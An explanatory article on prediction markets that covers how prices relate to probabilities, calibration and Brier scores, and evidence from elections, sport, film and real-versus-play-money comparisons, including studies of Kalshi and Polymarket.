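# What play-money and real-money prediction markets teach about forecasting AI

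## What is a prediction market, and how is its accuracy measured?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price lies between 0 and 100 cents, and people commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. Three economists at the University of Iowa opened an early electronic prediction market in 1988, on that year's US presidential election. Other exchanges have since listed contracts on films, sport, economic statistics and, more recently, what AI systems will be able to do. Whether a good record on elections is a reason to trust prices on AI depends partly on what prices mean and how to measure their accuracy.

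### How trading moves the price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 70 cents, and a trader thinks the event has an 80% chance. If she buys and is right about the chance, she gains 30 cents four times in five and loses 70 cents one time in five, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 cents a contract. Her buying uses up the cheapest offers, so the price rises, and she has reason to keep buying until it reaches 80 cents or she runs out of money. Someone who puts the chance at 60% has the same reason to sell. People who know something the price does not yet reflect can therefore profit from it, and their trades push the price towards their estimate of the probability.

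Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe a contract that the betting exchange TradeSports listed in the summer of 2003. It paid 100 dollars if Admiral John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, left his post by the end of August. Early trades implied about a 40% chance that he would leave. On 31 July a few reports cited insiders who expected him to resign, and within minutes the price reached about 80 dollars, hours before the news was widely known. It fell back towards 50 as August passed, then closed at 96 on the day he announced his departure.

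This can work even if some traders aren't shrewd, as long as the people who make the marginal trades are. The Iowa economists thought they had found such people among the active traders in their 1988 data. Scientific American's *When Markets Beat the Polls* (2008) reports that these traders staked an average of $56 each and earned 9.6%, while passive holders typically earned nothing. The journalist James Surowiecki doubts that such a class exists, arguing that no subgroup has enough money to sway prices in that way.

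On most exchanges, traders buy from and sell to each other through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. A trade happens when an offer to buy matches an offer to sell. The Iowa exchange issues new contracts by selling a bundle containing one contract on each candidate for 1 dollar. The bundle always pays back about 1 dollar, so the exchange isn't betting on any candidate.

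The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. It raises its price a little after someone buys and lowers it after someone sells. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films and film stars, uses one called the Virtual Specialist. Traders there don't have to wait for a partner, which matters when few people are interested in a contract.

Some contracts pay an amount that depends on the size of the outcome. In Iowa's vote-share market, a 2004 contract on John Kerry paid 1 cent for each percentage point of the vote he won, so its price was a forecast of his vote share, not his chance of winning. Researchers grade such contracts by their average error in percentage points. The measures described below for probability forecasts apply to contracts that pay all or nothing.

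### When the price is a probability

The habit of reading 70 cents as 70% rests on an assumption about how people bet. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what happens if traders care only about expected gain and each has a fixed budget. Such a trader stakes the whole budget on "yes" if she thinks the event likelier than the price implies, and on "no" otherwise. At a price of 70 cents every "yes" contract needs a "no" contract at 30 cents to match it, so 70% of the money has to be on "yes". Writing π for the price and q for a trader's belief, and assuming that rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, the price settles where

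π = P(q > π),

that is, where the share of traders who believe in a probability above the price equals the price. This condition fixes one percentile of the beliefs and leaves their average loose. At 70 cents, perhaps 70% of traders believe in a probability just above 70% while the rest are sure that the event will not happen, and the average belief is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Or 70% are certain that it will happen and the others sit just below 70%, which makes the average 91%. In general the average can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%.

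Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered an earlier draft of this argument. Their objection is to the betting behaviour: people who dislike risk do not stake everything on a small edge. They assume instead that traders weigh gains and losses in proportion to their wealth (economists speak of logarithmic utility). A trader with wealth y then buys

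y × (q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts. With 100 dollars, a belief of 80% and a price of 70 cents, that comes to about 48 contracts for 33 dollars, where Manski's trader would spend the full 100. Because demand now grows in step with the gap between belief and price, buying and selling balance exactly when the price equals the average belief, with richer traders counting for more. Two equally rich traders who believe 80% and 60% meet at 70 cents.

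Under other attitudes to risk, the price no longer exactly matches the average belief, but it is usually close. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price typically stayed within a point of the average. The gap grew as beliefs spread out and as prices approached 0 or 100 cents. They also had data from a football contest in which about 1,320 players per game stated probabilities, and prices on a real-money exchange were close to the players' average. In a survey of US consumers, estimates of the chance that a stock fund would rise by 10% in a year averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Because these opinions varied so widely, the model's price depended noticeably on the attitude to risk assumed.

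I would not read the exchange as a win for either side, but the practical upshot is fairly clear.

Manski's extreme cases require traders who bet everything and whose beliefs cluster at two points. When a contract's price is in the middle of the range and traders roughly agree, the price is a fair estimate of their average belief. Manski's caution applies mainly to long shots and to questions that sharply divide people. Both models also leave out the cost of waiting for the payout.

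A market pools what its traders know, so their average belief can be wrong when they have little good information. In 2003, TradeSports listed contracts on whether searchers would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by a given month. Wolfers and Zitzewitz remark that the traders could be misled as easily as the general public, since the public information was poor.

### Real money, play money and the main platforms

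Traders in a real-money market risk their own money, while traders in a play-money market use a currency that can't be redeemed for cash, though some sites give prizes. The San Diego Union-Tribune reported in 2007 that most prediction markets used play money because of US gambling rules. Play-money stakes can be very small. A new player on the Hollywood Stock Exchange starts with 2 million Hollywood Dollars, and in 2007 a $5 discount on a T-shirt took 10 million.

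The argument for real money is that people think harder when they could lose it. But players can build up a large play-money balance only by trading well, so the most influential accounts should belong to good forecasters, whereas anyone with a large salary can bet heavily on a real-money exchange. Prices on the two kinds of market can stay different because nobody can make a cash profit by buying on one and selling on the other. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that in August 2003, prices put George W. Bush's chance of re-election at 67% on real-money exchanges and 50% on the play-money site NewsFutures.

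Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from a few platforms. The oldest is the Iowa Electronic Markets, which its *About IEM* describes as a tool for research and teaching. The two largest data sets come from Kalshi and Polymarket. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed trades on both platforms up to the end of 2025.

| Platform | Stakes | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | Real money, with a 500-dollar limit | University exchange, open since 1988, best known for US elections |
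| TradeSports and Intrade | Real money | Sister exchanges for sport, politics and current events, both now closed |
| Kalshi | Real money | Exchange under the supervision of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| Polymarket | Real money | Blockchain exchange where people can trade under pseudonyms |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange | Play money | Market in films, film stars and awards, founded in 1996 |
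| Foresight Exchange | Play money | Non-profit site with many claims about science and technology |
| NewsFutures | Play money with prizes | Site for politics, finance, current events and sport |
| Hypermind | Play money with prizes | Successor to NewsFutures, mainly for politics and economics |
| Manifold | Play money | Site where any user can open a question on almost any subject |

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market, though people often group it with prediction markets. Its users state probabilities instead of trading, and the site scores and combines their forecasts.

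### Calibration and the Brier score

Prices are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their prices imply, so that about 70% of events priced at 70 cents happen. An event priced at 70 cents may fail to happen even if the price was right, so calibration can only be measured over a large set of settled contracts. Those contracts need to cover many separate events, because thousands of trades on one election all depend on the same result. Le's study used 4.9 million political trades from Kalshi, but they covered only about 850 events, and accounting for this made the study's margins of error far wider.

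The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose four people forecast ten events, of which five happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance, which is the base rate (the share of such events that happen). Ben gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Cat and Dan divide the events into the same two groups as Ben, but Cat gives them 60% and 40%, and Dan gives them 90% and 10%.

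| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Penalty for poor calibration | Credit for sorting | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Cat | 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| Dan | 90% and 10% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Cat is badly calibrated but still gets a better Brier score than Ann, who is perfectly calibrated, because Ann's forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. The score equals 0.25, which measures how uncertain these events were to begin with, plus the penalty for poor calibration, minus the credit for telling events apart. (Statisticians call this credit "resolution", but the platforms use that word for the decision on whether a contract pays.) Real markets can also have better scores despite worse calibration. Among the six subject areas on Kalshi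 that Le compared, political contracts had the best Brier score and the worst calibration.

The last column of the table gives the calibration slope, s, which records the direction of the error. To find it, turn each price into odds, so that 70 cents becomes 7 to 3, and ask to what power those odds must be raised to match what happened. If prices have no general lean towards "yes" or "no", the corrected probability for a price p is

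pˢ / (pˢ + (1 − p)ˢ).

A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged. A slope above 1, as with Cat, means prices are too close to 50%, while a slope below 1, as with Dan, means they are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the outcome, Le estimated a slope of 1.83, which converts a price of 70 cents to a probability of roughly 83%.

A slope above 1 is one way to express the favourite-longshot bias, in which likely events are priced too low and unlikely ones too high. Economists know it best from horse racing, where bets on extreme outsiders lose much more on average than bets on favourites. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found it on TradeSports. In July 2003, when the S&P 500 share index was at 985, a contract paying 100 dollars if the index ended the year below 600 was priced between 5 and 8 dollars, while option prices in Chicago implied a value of about 1 dollar.

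One explanation for why unlikely outcomes are overpriced is that traders misjudge small chances. But the bias can also arise when traders' beliefs are right on average, because someone betting against a 5-cent contract must put up 95 cents to win 5, so they run short of money sooner than the buyers.

Calibration also varies with the horizon, the time between a trade and the date the contract pays out. Prices tend to be less well calibrated at longer horizons, so a market that looks well calibrated on the eve of an election may have been much less so in the spring. Studies differ in how far back they look. Le sorted trades into nine bins by horizon. The shortest covered the final hour and the longest covered everything more than a month ahead, so a trade made five weeks before payout fell in the same bin as one made a year before.

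## How accurate have markets been on politics, entertainment and sport?

### Election markets against polls

Elections supply the longest record, and for most of it markets have been compared with opinion polls. In a 2008 paper, Berg, Nelson and Rietz of the University of Iowa compared Iowa market prices with polls for presidential elections from 1988 onwards. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2014), in *How to Forecast an Election*, report that the market outperformed the polls in these comparisons. They also quote the Iowa group's more modest conclusion about forecasts of the final result, that the market usually does about as well as the average poll and often slightly better.

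Traders on the Iowa market were typically young, white and well educated, with high family incomes, so a poll of them would give a badly skewed picture of voters. But a contract pays according to how the whole country votes, so traders who simply back the candidate they like can expect to lose money.

A raw poll is an awkward rival for a market, because it records how people would vote on the day of the interview, and early leads tend to shrink. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, cites an analysis of presidential elections from 1952 to 1996 that set the incumbent party's support in early September against its final share of the vote. The fitted line has a slope of 0.55 and passes through 50% of the vote at 47% in the polls, so that

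expected vote = 50 + 0.55 × (poll − 47).

A candidate of the incumbent party polling at 57% in September could therefore expect about 55.5% in November. Treating the September poll as a forecast overstates the lead, and a market can be more accurate than the poll merely because its traders know this.

Erikson and Wlezien made that argument in 2008. They corrected the polls for their usual drift, converted the corrected vote shares into probabilities of winning, and compared these with Iowa prices over several presidential elections up to 2004. The corrected polls did better. Erikson and Wlezien concluded that the prices contained little useful information that the polls did not.

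Rothschild replied that they had corrected only one side. Prices suffer from the favourite-longshot bias, which is just as well known as the drift in polls and just as easy to adjust for. He used the formula

P = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(p)),

where p is the price and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of 81%, and 85 cents into about 96%. Earlier researchers had estimated the figure of 1.64 from presidential markets between 1880 and 2004, so Rothschild did not tune it to the election he was studying.

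Rothschild compared Intrade's prices with two poll-based forecasts of the 2008 US election, using 50 state-level presidential contests and 24 Senate races over the last 130 days of the campaign. One forecast was his own correction of the polls. The other came from FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's website, which adjusts polls and turns them into probabilities of victory. On the eve of the vote, every method favoured all the Senate winners and all but one or two of the state-level presidential winners, so counting correct calls would not have shown which was most accurate. Rothschild compared squared errors instead, as the Brier score does.

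Intrade's raw prices were slightly less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, but its corrected prices were more accurate, most clearly in the presidential contests before mid-September. After the Republican convention, Intrade's prices and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts moved too far in response to a temporary rise in John McCain's support, and Rothschild's simpler correction of the polls was more accurate for a time. In the Senate races, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Rothschild also tested whether a forecaster who already had one set of probabilities would gain from adding another. Adding Intrade's prices nearly always helped, but in most of the tests he could not rule out that adding the polls to Intrade's prices made no difference.

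This answers Erikson and Wlezien only in part. Almost every uncertain race in 2008 went to the Democrat or the challenger to the incumbent party, so the 74 races amount to far fewer than 74 independent tests. The correction is also unstable. Rothschild found that a figure of 2.72, which turns a price of 70 cents into 92%, would have fitted 2008 better than 1.64. Someone reading the price before the election could not have known which figure to use.

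Vaughan Williams and Reade later studied a much larger set of elections, comparing 19,277 poll results from 394 US contests with prices from Iowa, Intrade and the betting exchange Betfair. They concluded that market prices were more accurate than the polls. But they treated each raw poll as a forecast of the result, which Erikson and Wlezien had already objected to. On the published evidence, markets beat raw polls, but their lead over a good statistical model of the polls is small and inconsistent.

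### The elections of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 presidential election made the new exchanges famous. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) describes a study by Vanderbilt University political scientists, which found that markets favored Donald Trump as early as October, while polls showed Kamala Harris ahead or a toss-up. Le recalls that presidential contracts traded near 62 cents on election evening. Trump's victory is weak evidence that 62% was a better estimate than 50%, because an event with a true chance of 62% is only 1.24 times as likely to happen as one with a chance of 50%.

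In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as the markets had predicted. *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) reproduces a post in which Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that prediction-market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98%. Polymarket claimed 98.4% for its own prices on the eve of the vote.

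These percentages count a favourite at 51 cents the same as one at 99 cents. They also come mostly from easy races. UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts* reports a caution from Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that many races were fairly predictable before election day and that the first counts left out races still undecided. Kalshi's earlier prices support his point about predictability. According to WGCU, Kalshi had the wrong favourite in 25 House races three months before the vote. If it listed all 435 seats, its favourites were already right in 94% of them, compared with the 96.6% it claimed at the end.

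A missed call also doesn't prove that a price was bad, since three in ten favourites priced at 70% should lose if prices are accurate. *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that both exchanges gave the Republican Darline Graham a 70% chance of winning the South Carolina Senate race, which she lost.

The New York Times scored the probabilities given by markets and by election forecasts, which are models that calculate odds from polls and other indicators. Markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), but they performed better as election day approached and the polls and forecasts became outdated. The newspaper ranked a model called FiftyPlusOne first over the whole campaign. Morris, the model's co-author, accepts in *The New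 York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that markets were ahead on individual races in the final days.

*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) also lists the chances different forecasters gave the Democrats just before the vote.

| Forecaster | Type | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
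| FiftyPlusOne | Model | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | Model | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | Market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Market | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | Model | 92–93% | About 50% |

Silver, who now publishes the Silver Bulletin, told Mansour that the better models had been more confident than the markets and had reached that view sooner. The table supports this for his own model and FiftyPlusOne, but The Economist's model gave each party about an even chance of winning the Senate. A market price is useful to an outsider because they would have had to know in advance which model to trust.

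In two other comparisons, Polymarket did worse than its rival in one and better in the other. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by people with outstanding records, whom it calls Superforecasters. For *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), its staff scored forecasts for 16 races as they stood the day before the election. Alaska was still undecided, so they gave two sets of Brier scores. The Superforecasters had 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 if the Democrat won there, and 0.108 and 0.130 if she lost. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) found that Polymarket beat Silver's model on the House races. The result surprised McClure, who warns against drawing a general conclusion from one contest.

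His warning applies to all of these rankings. In a year when Democrats won widely, any forecaster who leaned towards them in close races would score well, whether from skill or luck. In Good Judgment's four leading examples (Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan), its forecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket's odds did, and the Democrat won.

The markets' record was poorer in some of the year's other elections. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. In Florida's Democratic Senate primary, Angie Nixon won by more than ten points after Kalshi had priced her at about 5 cents. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes a report by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, on Kalshi's prices the day before 645 primary contests. In the races the group classed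 as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than their prices implied. At that rate, a candidate priced at 20 cents would win about 26% of the time.

That is the reverse of the favourite-longshot bias. The finding comes from a single analysis by an advocacy group, and it depends on which races the group counted as competitive. But a plausible explanation is that primaries usually attract fewer polls than general elections, so traders have less information.

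### Calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket

A few election nights are not enough to establish how well calibrated markets are, because the results of races on the same night tend to be correlated. The exchanges' full trading records cover many more events. Le analysed 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts, starting in July 2021 for Kalshi and March 2023 for Polymarket. Le compared each trade's price with the eventual outcome, leaving out prices below 5 or above 95 cents, and estimated calibration slopes separately by subject and by time left before the contract closed.

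The table gives the results for Kalshi. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. The average gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the price and how often events at that price happened.

| Subject | Slope, final 48 hours | Slope, 2 days to a week before | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.93 to 1.55 | 1.83 | 11.7 points | 0.119 |
| Sport | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.8 points | 0.185 |
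| Cryptocurrency prices | 0.99 to 1.21 | 1.12 | 0.7 points | 0.174 |
| Finance | 0.82 to 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.6 points | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.69 to 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.6 points | 0.172 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 to 1.02 | 1.07 | 2.2 points | 0.160 |

Sports prices are close to ideally calibrated in the last two days. Sport still has the worst Brier score of the six subjects, because many matches are hard to call and a well-calibrated price for them stays near 50 cents. Political prices are more informative about who will win, but they understate the favourite's chances. In Le's estimate, which didn't assume a fixed formula, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time and weather events at the same price about 69%. In every subject except entertainment, the slope was higher for trades made more than a month ahead than for those made in the final day.

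The political pattern also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45, compared with 1.06 for sport. On Kalshi it holds for several kinds of political contract, including those on governors, the Electoral College and the mayor of New York. Le's findings on large trades are less secure. On Kalshi, political trades of over 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades, although one might expect people who stake more to know more. On Polymarket the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

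The political trades on Kalshi that Le studied cover few separate events, and many of those events share a cause. When Le allowed for this dependence, about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes turned out to be noise, but politics still differed from the other subjects. Some of that difference could come from a few years in which favourites happened to do well, and the record is too short to rule that out.

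*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) examines what a buyer on Kalshi would have earned at each price. The data cover 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. For each contract, the paper uses the last price before closing and, where available, the last price on each of the ten preceding days. This gives 313,972 prices, counting both the "yes" and "no" sides.

Prices became more accurate each day as closing approached, but they showed a clear favourite-longshot bias. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit before fees. The average return over all contracts was −20%, even though every dollar one trader loses is won by another, because the average counts each contract equally and losses on cheap contracts are large in proportion to the stake. Bürgi and colleagues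 give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, whose buyers lose 40% of their stake. Buyers of a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gain only about 3%.

A buyer and a forecaster should take different lessons from these figures. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profits on "yes" contracts:

average profit in cents = −1.74 + 0.034 × price in cents.

On this line, a contract at 5 cents loses about 1.6 cents, one at 50 cents breaks even, and one at 95 cents gains about 1.5 cents. An error of one or two percentage points therefore costs buyers of long shots a large share of their stake. It rarely matters to someone who only wants a probability, unless the event is so unlikely that 3% and 5% call for different decisions.

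More trading did little to remove the bias. It was largest in the fifth of contracts with the least money staked, but across the other four-fifths it did not shrink steadily as volumes rose. The bias looked weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. Traders who post offers and wait (the "makers" of the title) did better than the "takers" who accept those offers, though both lost money on cheap contracts.

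The two Kalshi studies disagree about where the bias is worst. Le found it strongest in politics and almost absent from cryptocurrency prices. The regressions by Bürgi and colleagues showed the most bias in cryptocurrency, and their estimate for politics was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Le gave large trades more weight and left out the extremes of the price range. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day regardless of size and excluded markets that reset every hour, and two-thirds of their prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more. The studies therefore don't give readers a single adjustment for correcting Kalshi prices, even within one subject.

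### How much a market adds to a simple model

*The Power of Play (2000)*, a technical report from the NEC Research Institute, found that film prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, were good forecasts of box-office takings. Prices on nominees for the Oscars, Emmys and Grammys were also accurate estimates of their chances of winning. How useful the market is depends on how well someone could have forecast the same things without it.

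In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared the accuracy of a market in each of film, American football and baseball with that of a baseline that ignores all details of the event and a model that uses only two or three easily available facts.

In football the baseline gives the home team a 58% chance in every game, since home teams had won 58% of games over 31 years. The simple model adds each team's recent record:

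chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away) / 2,

where R is the share of its last 16 games that a team has won. If the home team has won 12 of 16 and the visitors 4 of 16, the model gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = 83%. It knows nothing of injuries, weather or tactics. The baseball model has the same form, with a home advantage of 54% and records over 162 games.

Goel and colleagues forecast opening-weekend revenue for 97 films released between September 2008 and September 2009. They derived the market forecast from each film's price on the Hollywood Stock Exchange the day before release. Their simple model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the preceding week. The baseline predicted $8.1 million for every film.

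The table shows each method's typical error, measured as the square root of its average squared error. For the two rows on winning, the square of this figure is the Brier score.

| What they forecast | Market | Simple model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: home team wins | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Football: final points difference | 13.3 points | 13.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Baseball: home team wins | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
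| Film: opening revenue, on a logarithmic scale | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The markets came first or tied for first throughout, but the margins were slim. The Las Vegas football betting market predicted the points difference 3% more accurately than the simple model and only 1% more accurately than the average prediction of entrants in an online prize contest. On film, the Hollywood Stock Exchange was 6% more accurate than the simple model. Its error of 0.65 means that a typical forecast missed by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the simple model and 6.7 for the baseline.

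Sports leagues try to keep games close, which may leave little for any method to predict. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the football test on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The baseline did worse on these games, but the simple model still trailed the markets by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. To check whether the football market was a poor one, they also added information about which teams were playing and found that this did not improve on its forecasts.

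The percentages make the simple model look somewhat better than it is. Much of the error in football comes from unforeseeable luck, which inflates every method's score. Measured from the baseline, the football model cut the error by 0.8 points and the market cut it by 1.2, so the market's improvement was 50% larger. In film, the two-fact model captured about 97% of the market's improvement, but its facts became available only in the last week before release. The Hollywood Stock Exchange lists films well before that, and this comparison did not test its earlier prices.

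Markets can also react faster than a model that someone has to update. Goel and colleagues mention a contract on Colin Powell winning the 1996 Republican nomination. Its price collapsed within minutes of Powell scheduling a press conference, before he said he would not run. They doubt that most decisions need answers that quickly.

A simple model can come this close to a market because sport and film have many similar past cases. The football model needs 16 earlier games from each team, and the film model was trained on 96 other releases. Traders can use the same history. The best evidence of calibration comes from questions of this kind, close to the outcome. Two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data were on sport, and Bürgi and colleagues looked no more than ten days ahead.

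## Does real money make the forecasts better?

Play-money markets have produced some good forecasts of football and film, though economists have mostly expected them to do worse than real-money markets. The evidence is mixed, and whether real money improves forecasts seems to depend on the kind of question.

### How cash and play money could each help

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) divides a market's work into three tasks: getting people to act on what they really believe, giving them a reason to look for information, and combining their opinions into one price.

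Real money probably gives traders a stronger reason to search for information. Suppose a few days of reading would show that a contract priced at 60 cents has a 70% chance of paying out a dollar. A trader who can buy 100 contracts before the price moves expects to gain 10 dollars, too little to justify the reading. If she can buy 50,000, she expects to gain 5,000 dollars. On a play-money site, the same discovery earns her a higher place in the rankings and perhaps a small prize. Real money may also lead traders to bet more when they are more confident, so that their well-founded opinions move prices more than their guesses do.

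Play money may do better at combining opinions. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, richer traders have more influence on the price. Suppose a trader who has studied a question believes the probability is 80%, and one who hasn't believes it is 50%. The price settles at 53 cents if the uninformed trader has nine times as much money as the informed one, and at 77 cents if the informed trader has nine times as much. Traders build play-money fortunes mainly by trading well, so influence should follow skill more closely than in real-money markets, where traders can also bet money they earned elsewhere.

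The economists E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz argued the opposite. They suggested that bad forecasters in a real-money market eventually run out of cash and leave, so the well-informed traders remain, while a play-money site keeps its losers. Both sides expect their preferred kind of market to weed out poor traders.

### The football experiment

In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, the cognitive scientist Emile Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls challenging the economist Justin Wolfers to bet on whether real-money markets forecast better than NewsFutures, the play-money site Servan-Schreiber ran. They bet a French wine against a Californian one and decided the winner by comparing forecasts of American football games.

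The test covered 208 National Football League games between September and December 2003. For each game, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and two co-authors took the last price before noon on game day from NewsFutures and from TradeSports, the real-money exchange. The traders did not know that anyone was recording their prices. A typical game attracted about 100 traders on NewsFutures, and the average TradeSports contract drew $7,530 in trades.

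The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest, ProbabilityFootball, against 1,947 people. Each entrant stated a probability for every game and received

points = 100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)².

A forecast of 90% scored 96 points if the team won and −224 if it lost. This scoring rule is the Brier score on a different scale. In the table, the mean absolute error is the average probability that a forecaster gave to the team that lost.

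| Measure | Average of contestants' forecasts | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Brier score | 0.227 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Place in the contest after 14 weeks | 39th | 12th | 11th |

The play-money market was ahead by 0.003 on the first measure, with a published standard error of 0.016. If that standard error is right, the test was weak, because the 95% range for the difference runs from 0.028 in favour of real money to 0.034 in favour of play money. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5, and TradeSports did only 0.061 better than that. The test could have missed a difference half as large as that improvement.

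The published standard error is too large, however, because it was calculated as if the two markets had priced different games. They priced the same games, so an upset hurt both. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also ran a test that accounts for this, in which they randomly swapped the two markets' forecasts 10,000 times. The actual difference was larger than 62.3% of the differences produced by swapping. This implies a standard error of about 0.003, which narrows the range to between 0.003 in favour of real money and 0.009 in favour of play money.

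Even so, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference was at least about 0.009. That is more than twice the 0.004 by which TradeSports beat the contestants' average forecast. In football, better forecasters can gain only a small advantage, as Goel and colleagues also found with a simple model.

Two further checks on the same data add little. Trading on NewsFutures whenever its price differed from the one on TradeSports would have returned 8.0%, and the reverse strategy 4.8%, if those trades had been available. Both returns are positive, so an average of the two prices might have been more accurate than either one. A regression of results on prices gave the markets almost equal weights, 0.50 and 0.51, but its standard errors were above 0.7, so it could hardly have shown that either market was better.

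NewsFutures finished the season sixth in the contest and TradeSports eighth, so Wolfers lost his wager. The paper cautions that newspapers, television and large betting markets already scrutinise every team, so traders need little extra reward to find information. The experiment mostly tested how well each market combines opinions that are already well informed.

### Results from other subjects

However, a 2006 comparison by Rosenbloom and Notz found that real money was more accurate for some events outside team sport. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) summarises the results. Real and play money did not differ significantly in baseball, basketball and hockey. Real money was significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and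 politics.

They attributed the pattern to bookmakers' published odds. Anyone trading on a hockey game can look up the Las Vegas odds, so play-money traders start from a good forecast that others have paid for. Where no odds are published, people with better information go to the market that pays them for it. This explanation fits politics better than tennis or golf, because bookmakers also offer odds on those sports. The result for the Dow may reflect attention more than research, because a trader can improve a forecast of the day's direction by watching the index.

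Prediction market websites differ in their users and rules as well as their currency, so a difference in accuracy between two sites may not be due to the currency. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) avoided much of this problem by analysing 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, a site that offered contracts in both currencies. Across all contracts, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

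The second comparison deserves more weight because the first mixes easy events with hard ones. But it doesn't show why the cash prices were better. Cash might make the same people work harder, or it might attract people who already know more. The reason matters to anyone designing a market, though not to someone who only reads the price. A site that offers cash prizes without attracting better-informed people would gain only from extra effort.

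Films are the main exception to this pattern outside sport. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano compared real-money prices in Iowa with play-money prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. They measured each error as the gap between forecast and box-office takings, divided by the average of the two. The mean error was 0.41 in Iowa and 0.31 on the Hollywood exchange, a difference that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time.

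The comparison was uneven, because the Hollywood exchange had hundreds of thousands of players at the start of this period and more than a million by 2003, while Iowa restricted its film markets to people with a university connection. In nearly half of the Iowa markets, every trader was a business student who had received a stake of $5 or $10 and had to make at least two trades for a course. The researchers also had to convert Iowa's prices, which covered ranges of box-office takings, into a single forecast.

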